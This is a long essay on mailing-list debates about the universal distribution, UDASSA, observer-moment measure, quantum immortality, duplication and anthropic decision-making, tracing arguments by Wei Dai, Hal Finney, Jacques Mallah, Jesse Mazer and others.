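The guess also depends on using a computer that can encode exceptions in very few bits. The program must look for the pattern and do something different when it appears. If this takes e extra bits, the combined weight falls to 2^-(n+e), and e must be between 1 and about 3.3 to give Finney's range. If it took 20 extra bits, the universes with exceptions would be only a millionth as probable as the lawful one. The prediction therefore depends on a small difference in program length, which varies from one computer to another.

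These exceptions also probably wouldn't be violations of law. If the same arrangement of particles always produced the same strange result, physicists would call this regularity a new law, though an ugly one. The universal distribution would then predict somewhat untidy laws rather than lawlessness.

Saibal Mitra found a different problem. Suppose program p_i runs i identical copies of an observer. Writing down i takes about log2(i) bits, so the weight of p_i is proportional to 1/i. But p_i contains i copies, so if each copy counts fully, the observer is equally likely to be in p_1, p_2, p_3 and so on. Equal probabilities over infinitely many programs can't sum to 1, so Mitra concluded that weights must fall faster than 2^-n, where n is the program's length in bits.

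Dai had met a similar difficulty four years earlier. In *possibilities for I and Q*, Dai (1998) listed possible measures over observers' experiences. He considered giving every experience the full weight of its world, but rejected this at once because worlds with very many observers would dominate. He also suggested dividing each world's weight among its observers, or applying the universal distribution directly to experiences.

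### Can we test a measure?

In January 1999 Dai argued that treating yourself as a random selection can explain what you already know but can't predict anything new. He compared it to a card game, where the odds of getting your hand help explain why you have it but no longer help you play once you have seen it. Finney replied that if the idea that everything exists led to a new prediction about the universe, and observation confirmed it, this would be dramatic evidence for the idea.

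In April 2003, Finney reported Rees's test of the cosmological constant, an attempt at such a prediction. He added that the same reasoning applies to other physical constants.

He also reported Rees's answer to people who call other universes unscientific because nobody can observe them. Rees described four kinds of galaxy: those beyond the range of present telescopes, those that nobody could observe until the remote future, those from our own big bang that nobody will ever observe, and those in separate universes. Almost everyone accepts the first two kinds and many accept the third, so Rees thought we shouldn't be too negative about the fourth. This weakens the objection, but it isn't evidence for other universes. We have good reason to believe in the third kind because we can test the theory that predicts it.

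The test of the cosmological constant depends on the measure it assumes. If all values between zero and the threshold for galaxies to form are equally common, the chance of finding ours below a thousandth of the threshold is 0.1 per cent. If each factor-of-ten range is equally common instead, very small values are no surprise. A failed test would therefore count against a multiverse combined with a particular measure, and someone could keep the multiverse by changing the measure. A successful test would support the idea that constants vary, but would give little evidence about whether universes with entirely different laws exist. The universal distribution might even change the prediction, because it would give extra weight to zero, which is much easier to describe than most numbers.

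### Starting from universes or from observers

Marchal also needed a measure that makes lawful experiences common, but he started from a person's present state rather than from universes. He therefore thought the universal distribution would settle the matter directly only if your generalised brain were the entire universe. Each of your states would then be a state of a whole universe and would have that universe's weight. If your brain is smaller, many different universes contain it, and we need a rule for combining their weights.

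Finney suggested such a rule in *Re: Which is Fundamental?* (May 2005). He would find the measure of each universe from its shortest program, use it to give a measure to each observer-moment in that universe, and then add up the measures of the same observer-moment across all the universes that contain it. You would predict your future by comparing the measures of the observer-moments you identify with. But Finney had no satisfactory way to get from the measure of a universe to the measure of an observer, and Marchal thought the universal distribution fell short at this same step.

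Finney thought an approach that began only with observers couldn't estimate measure in advance, though he added that Marchal might have a method. Finney's own approach had the advantage of a definite formula, though the formula depends on the choice of computer. Marchal's didn't assume that you belong to one particular universe, but it provided no weights.

### From Dai's proposal to UDASSA

Dai had already proposed a way to get from universes to observers. In *consciousness based on information or computation?*, Dai (1999) described one computer running a conscious program while a second merely copies its state after every step. Does the second machine double the measure of the experience? Dai made his proposal in the same thread a week later, on 21 January 1999, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*.

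On 30 January Finney explained why a very short program that counts upwards is a problem. It will eventually print every string of bits, including a complete description of your mind, so why aren't we products of that program? Dai's answer was that we must also consider how hard it is to find the mind in the output. Picking out one particular million-bit string from a list of all such strings takes about a million bits.

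An observer-moment therefore gets most of its weight from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and another that locates the observer-moment within it. If the parts take U and P bits, the program contributes 2^-(U+P). Finney applied this to a vat of water, where some selection of colliding molecules will match the firing of your neurons. Selecting them would take a program about as complex as a full simulation of your brain, so the water contributes almost nothing to your consciousness. The idea also helps with Mitra's problem. Picking out one of i copies takes about log2(i) bits, so the copies share the weight of their universe instead of each getting all of it.

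Finney gave his fullest summary on 10 July 2005 in *UD + ASSA* (Finney, 2005). It combined the universal distribution with the ASSA, which he called the absolute self-*selection* assumption, hence the name UDASSA. He assumed that only patterns of information exist, including numbers, universes and observer-moments, and that you are more likely to be a pattern with high measure. He acknowledged that this seems to suggest you might be a table or the number 3. He answered by comparing only patterns similar to us in nature and complexity, but the theory doesn't specify how similar they must be.

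Within days he was describing its problems. Nobody can compute the universal distribution exactly, so if it governs what we experience, we are interacting with actual infinities, which he had just argued was impossible. Dai had raised another difficulty on 13 July in *is induction unformalizable?*. In his example, aliens offer to sell us boxes that can tell whether any program will ever halt, and the boxes pass every test. No computer can do this, so the universal distribution gives such boxes a probability of zero, and nobody who relies on it could ever accept that they work.

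The many-worlds interpretation posed another problem, as Dai had also pointed out. If a universe splits in two at every quantum event, each split adds one bit to the information needed to locate an observer. After N events, each branch has only 2^-N of the universe's weight. A universe whose apparent randomness comes from a short program doesn't need these extra bits. Finney therefore considered whether a theory of all universes might show that the many-worlds interpretation is false. In that case, a short program would have determined everything that has happened to us since the big bang.

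This seems to go too far. Each branch has very little weight, but there are 2^N of them, so together they keep the universe's full weight. Someone who samples from all observer-moments could easily land in one of them. The argument would favour the short program only if we knew that it could produce our own history.

In the same post Finney listed eight predictions, which he called very powerful. He predicted, among other things, that a fairly simple program should be able to express the laws of physics, that the universe shouldn't be much bigger than human life requires, and that there shouldn't be vastly more aliens than humans, or vastly more people in the future than are alive today. The theory was meant to explain the first of these, so that prediction adds little support. The last resembles the Doomsday Argument, but the theory can also weaken that argument. Nelson (2007), in *What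 are the consequences of UD+ASSA?*, suggested that we are easier to locate than a typical person in a crowded galactic empire. That would give us more weight and make it less surprising to find ourselves living before the empire.

By then Dai had turned against the theory. In September 2007 he argued against the ASSA, using a thought experiment about copying, and then against the universal distribution. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) repeated that no computer is privileged and that computation covers only a small part of mathematics. He had tried weighting structures by the length of their descriptions in set theory, but this raised the question of which set theory to use. Marchal replied that he roughly agreed.

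The computer scientist Paul Christiano reached the same idea independently in 2011, and added a note crediting Dai to *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*. According to *UDASSA*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, Dai said he had given up the idea in favour of updateless decision theory, a way of choosing actions without first assigning a probability to being one observer or another. The discussion continued on the forum LessWrong, where the *UDASSA* topic page lists essays by Joe Carlsmith from 2021 and Jacob Falkovich from 2023.

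Rice's page also describes a strange consequence of locating observers by program. If one person's position takes ten fewer bits to specify than another's, perhaps because the first person lives near an obvious landmark, the first person's experiences have 2^10, or about a thousand, times the weight. Moving around would change your measure without you feeling any difference.

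## What should a person expect when copied, or when facing death?

In January 2003 Tim May told the list that the same calculations apply whether other worlds are real or merely possible. He asked for any argument that quantum worlds give different probabilities, and saw no difference as long as nobody can move between worlds. George Levy called this a good point but didn't know how to take it further.

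May's claim works for ordinary bets. A 50% chance of rain is an equally good reason to carry an umbrella whether it rains in half of the worlds or there is one world whose weather we can't predict. Death seems different. In a single world, a 50% chance of dying is a 50% chance that your experiences end. If both outcomes happen, somebody who remembers being you will certainly be alive afterwards, and perhaps you should expect to be that person.

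### Exact duplicates

The puzzle arises even without quantum mechanics, because an infinite universe also contains people exactly like you. In the October 2003 thread "a possible paradox", Federico Marulli raised his puzzle about gases that never spread out and also asked what would happen if entropy, which quantifies disorder, suddenly began to fall in our own region. King's test for "magical" regions checks whether large quantities of gas behave as we would expect from the behavior of single particles. It can't rule out such a change, because a region that behaves normally until tonight passes the test. To expect a normal tomorrow, we also need a measure over all the regions that share our past.

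In the same thread, Finney told Stathis Papaioannou that such duplicates are exact, because a finite region can hold only a limited amount of information, a limit called the Bekenstein bound. Inflation produces infinitely many regions the size of our observable universe. It adds new space forever, and because relativity makes space and time partly interchangeable, a universe that grows endlessly when seen from outside appears from inside to have been infinitely large from the start.

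The state of our own region will recur among the other regions if each has some chance of producing it, and random starting conditions should provide that chance. If you are about to die in an accident, infinitely many exact duplicates of you are in the same position, and a freak event will save a small fraction of them.

Garriga and Vilenkin had once proposed that a civilisation try to survive by sending messages into new "daughter universes". Finney dismissed this plan because the messages would reach a zero share of infinitely many regions, whereas these lucky duplicates are a tiny but fixed share of all your duplicates.

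King gave Papaioannou a different answer, which James Rose quoted in the same thread. King said you can regard any universe as n identical universes, just as 1 is the sum of n pieces of size 1/n, and these universes become different over time. He thought this picture and the usual one, in which a single universe splits, were both valid. If so, the number of copies of you in a quantum multiverse is arbitrary, since n can be any number, and only the share of the total that goes to each outcome matters.

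### Which later experiences are yours?

In November, in the thread "Quantum accident survivor", David Barrett-Lennard asked whether branches interact and what this would mean for "identity". King's distinction between interference and interaction partly answers this. We see interference when we leave a quantum system alone. Once we interact with it, each of its possibilities includes a version of us, who experiences one outcome and can no longer affect the other versions. Barrett-Lennard still found it strange to call universes independent while adding their wave functions to make predictions.

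This explains why the versions lead separate lives, but not which of them you should expect to become. Jesse Mazer's answer, developed in replies to Dai (2007) in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, combined absolute measure with similarity to your present observer-moment. Suppose a patient's delusions of being Napoleon happen to match Napoleon's real memories. Could one of Napoleon's experiences continue in the patient? Mazer doubted that such questions always have a yes-or-no answer. You could change a computation one bit at a time until it no longer resembled the original, and it seems implausible that changing a single bit would stop it from being a continuation.

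He therefore proposed something like p(A→B) = S(A,B) × m(B), where S(A,B) is the similarity of B to A and m is absolute measure. He combined this with his earlier requirement that each observer-moment, like a tank of water, receives as much as it gives out: m(B) = Σ m(A) × p(A→B). Substituting the first formula into the second and dividing by m(B) gives

Σ m(A) × S(A,B) = 1 for every B.

If a theory of consciousness supplied the similarities, we could try to solve these equations for the measures. But the probabilities of leaving A must also add up to 1, so Σ S(A,B) × m(B) = 1 for every A, where the sum runs over B. The two sets of equations are identical if S(A,B) always equals S(B,A). It probably doesn't, because adults remember childhood but children don't remember adulthood. There are then twice as many equations as unknowns, and in general no solution exists. The simple formula therefore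 can't be right as it stands, though a more careful one might avoid this problem.

### Quantum immortality

James Higgo's *Quantum Theory of Immortality* (1998) was an early argument on the list for quantum immortality. In his example, a motorcyclist is deciding whether to overtake a car, which would be fatal. The decision depends on a calcium ion in the brain, which has a 50% chance of activating a receptor. Onlookers in half of the universes see an accident, but Higgo argued that the motorcyclist is certain to experience the decision that leads to survival.

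Jacques Mallah disagreed, arguing that your total measure falls in proportion to your apparent chance of survival. He compared this to killing 50 of 100 copies of you, which he said would give you a 50% chance of being killed. Finney replied that if the 100 copies were identical, you would still be alive.

The RSSA supports Higgo's view because it counts only the observer-moments that continue your present one, and the dead have no observer-moments. The ASSA weights every observer-moment by its measure, so moments in rare branches remain unlikely.

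Suppose everyone lives to 80, and half of the remaining branches end in death at age 80 and every ten years after that. If each year before 80 has a measure of 1, those years have a total measure of 80. The next decade adds 10 × 1/2 = 5, the one after it adds 2.5, and so on, so the years after 80 add a total of 10. The whole life therefore has a measure of 90.

The years after 120 have a combined measure of 0.625. Under the ASSA, someone who doesn't know their own age should assign a probability of 0.625/90, or 1 in 144, to being over 120, and about 1 in 37,000 to being over 200. Under the RSSA, a 79-year-old can be certain of experiencing both ages, although an outside observer would give that person a 1 in 32 chance of living past their 120th birthday and a 1 in 8,192 chance of living past their 200th.

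Suppose that survivors inherit the measure of those who die, so that a person's total never falls. If such a life lasts 80,000 years, only one moment in a thousand comes before the age of 80. Someone who follows the ASSA and finds themselves under 80 has strong evidence against lives of this kind. Mazer found both this argument and quantum immortality plausible, and looked for a way to keep both. He imagined future minds that merge by replaying entire human lives, so that many moments in their very long lives would feel like ours. He admitted that this was far-fetched.

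Papaioannou thought there was no conflict. If everyone lived for exactly 120 years and one minute, you would be foolish to guess that you were in your last minute, but you would certainly reach it. Similarly, your measure could fall steeply with age while you still lived forever. Standish replied that the ASSA doesn't guarantee that you will experience old age, because it samples your experience from all observer-moments.

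Papaioannou's example shows that a rare experience can be inevitable. But everyone in it reaches the last minute with undiminished measure, whereas in the quantum case death removes nearly all the measure before then. The example doesn't settle whether we may ignore that loss, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Mallah returned to the list in February 2009 to discuss a new paper against quantum immortality. It included an argument about chaotic brains, which form by chance. Soon after the big bang, every possible arrangement of particles had a tiny measure, and chaotic brains vastly outnumbered brains like ours. If a person's measure could never change, chaotic brains would still outnumber brains like ours, and we should expect to be one of them. Quentin Anciaux replied that the argument assumes an absolute measure over all observer-moments, so it doesn't affect the RSSA.

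A more practical objection is that few deaths are instantaneous. Mallah quoted Tegmark, who expected his brain cells to fail gradually until he died, "sort of like when an amoeba croaks". Standish (2009), in *KevinTryon: Jacques Mallah*, thought this described what quantum immortality might be like rather than refuting it. He expected a "good innings", followed perhaps by senility, rebirth as a different consciousness, or uploading to a computer. Allowing these outcomes makes the prediction much weaker, since it is hard to see how rebirth without your memories differs from your death and somebody else's birth.

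Supporters of many worlds still disagree about quantum immortality. O'Brien (2025) explains in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* that Tegmark took the idea seriously, but that Sean Carroll, David Papineau and David Wallace reject it.

### Should we expect to be newborns?

Standish objected to the ASSA in turn. If our measure falls as we branch, he argued, our youngest moments have the most measure, so Mallah's argument "predicts that we should be neonatal infants".

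Saibal Mitra had answered this charge in a 2003 post, which Mallah quoted in 2009. Any particular state you might be in at age 30 has much less measure than one at age 4, because your life has branched many more times by then. But there are also many more possible states at 30, and their total measure is the same as the total at 4, minus the measure of the branches in which you died.

Papaioannou pointed out that children still have more measure than adults because some people die before adulthood. Mallah supposed that 10% of people die between 4 and 30. If those were the only two ages, you would have a 1/1.9 = 53% chance of being 4 and a 47% chance of being 30, a difference too small to support any conclusion. Adulthood also lasts longer than childhood, so you are more likely to be an adult. Papaioannou asked whether an adult's consciousness should feel more thinly spread. Mallah said no,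 because measure affects how common an experience is, not what it feels like.

In *Measure Increases or Decreases?*, Levy (2009) doubted that measure falls at all. He suggested that it might grow with entropy, and that it is infinite to begin with because it covers a continuum. But a continuum can have a finite measure, just as a line segment contains infinitely many points and has a finite length. In quantum mechanics the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the old one, as Mitra's answer requires. The ASSA therefore doesn't predict that we should be newborns. In the example life with a total measure of 90, the first year has a share of only 1/90.

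### Is losing a copy like dying in another branch?

In November 2002 Finney discussed duplication on the Extropians list with a member called GTS. If you stay alive only when ten quantum coins all land heads, one of 1,024 versions of you survives, and Finney agreed that your chance of survival is about 0.001. He thought copying was different. Suppose somebody pauses a conscious program, makes 999 copies, runs all 1,000 until they differ slightly, and then permanently shuts down 999 of them. Finney thought the program could expect to survive, because we can trace a stream of consciousness from beginning to end. He asked GTS whether secretly making 999 copies of a person overnight, and killing the copies a day later, would give that person only a 0.001 chance of survival.

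However, tracing a stream of consciousness doesn't distinguish the two cases, because we can also trace one from the person who tosses the coins to the version who sees ten heads. And once the programs differ, 999 of them are about to end, although each remembers being the original.

Finney gave a better explanation in April 2005, based on program length. Each branch has less measure than the original universe because specifying it takes extra bits. Copying someone within a deterministic universe needs no extra information, so the universe keeps its measure and the person's measure doubles. On this view, making and then killing 999 copies leaves you with the measure you started with, whereas the ten coins leave you with 1/1,024 of it.

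Mazer asked what the doubling is relative to, since copying the entire planet would not give any person more measure relative to any other. Finney replied that copying a planet was too impractical to be a useful example, but agreed that the moments after copying would have more measure than those before.

How a program locates an observer also matters. If it uses coordinates, each copy has its own address, so a second copy adds weight. If it searches for a pattern and then chooses among the matches, the copies share the original weight. Finney's explanation therefore needs something like the coordinate method.

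That June, Finney asked Papaioannou to imagine being copied, with one copy waking up in Washington and the other in Moscow. After an hour, a computer starts running ten copies of the Moscow version, which then experience an event, E. How strongly should you expect E beforehand? If you apply the RSSA one step at a time, the answer is 1/2, because you have even odds of waking up in Moscow and everyone there experiences E. If you sample from all the observer-moments at the time of E, the answer is 10/11.

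Finney wasn't sure which answer was right, because he doubted that identity continues over time. But he noticed that the second answer would have practical consequences. If your measure rose and fell on alternate days, you would have a reason to schedule pleasant events for the high-measure days.

In early 2004 Mazer had asked for a case in which the two rules give different predictions even if absolute and relative measures balance. Finney's example doesn't quite qualify, because the measure in Moscow grows from 1 to 10 without any flowing in from elsewhere.

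### From expectations to decisions

In September 2007 Dai offered a thought experiment against the ASSA. A mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and will support your family if you guess correctly whether a fair ten-sided die landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 more copies of you before you answer. All the copies are identical and must give the same answer.

If every outcome of the die occurs in its own universe, there are 91 copies of you in the universe with 0 and one in each of the other nine. Under the ASSA, you have a 91% chance of being in the universe with 0. But answering "0" gets your family support in one universe, while answering "not 0" gets it support in nine. Dai would answer "not 0", because the number of copies doesn't affect what happens to his family.

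Finney agreed with the choice but not the conclusion. He thought that if the copies ran for days and became 91 different people, the belief that you were in the larger group would be compelling, yet you would still ignore it when choosing. The choice therefore couldn't show that the belief was wrong. Dai replied that if we ignore the probability in the end, there is little reason to calculate it.

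Papaioannou pointed out that the experiment copies you but not your family. If each copy were given a reward for itself instead, answering "0" would benefit 91 people and answering "not 0" would benefit nine, so following the ASSA would lead to the better answer.

The ASSA can also give the right answer in Dai's original case if you account for the copies deciding together. The 91% for the universe with 0 is spread over 91 copies who make a single decision, so it counts as 0.91/91 = 0.01. The other nine universes have one copy each and keep their total of 0.09, which restores the odds of nine to one in favour of "not 0". Finney could keep his belief about where he is, but only by adding a correction that cancels its effect on the choice, which is close to Dai's point.

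Dai had proposed deciding without such beliefs long before he rejected the ASSA. In *no need for anthropic reasoning*, Dai (2001) imagined an unconscious oracle that answers questions to achieve some goal. It finds every instance of itself that is considering the same question, works out what would happen if they all gave the same answer, for each possible answer, and chooses the one with the best results. Dai argued that people could do the same. To decide whether to accept a bet on a coin, you can compare the consequences, across all the worlds, of every instance of you accepting or refusing, without asking how likely you are to be in a world with heads.

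Mallah objected that you still need to know how much measure the worlds with heads and the worlds with tails have. He was right, since Dai's procedure uses a measure of worlds, but it doesn't treat you as a random sample from the observers in them. Mallah also argued that finding out what is true is a different task from choosing what to do. Dai answered that anthropic reasoning can't exist apart from a decision theory, because nothing would constrain beliefs that never affected our actions. He later developed this approach into updateless decision theory.

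Higgo's motorcyclist then has to decide whether to accept a fatal accident in half of the worlds. Anyone who cares about the people left behind has a strong reason not to, whatever the motorcyclist would experience. But Dai had told Mallah that people can care about any property of the whole structure of computation, so Dai's approach can't show that someone who cares only about the surviving branches is making a mistake.
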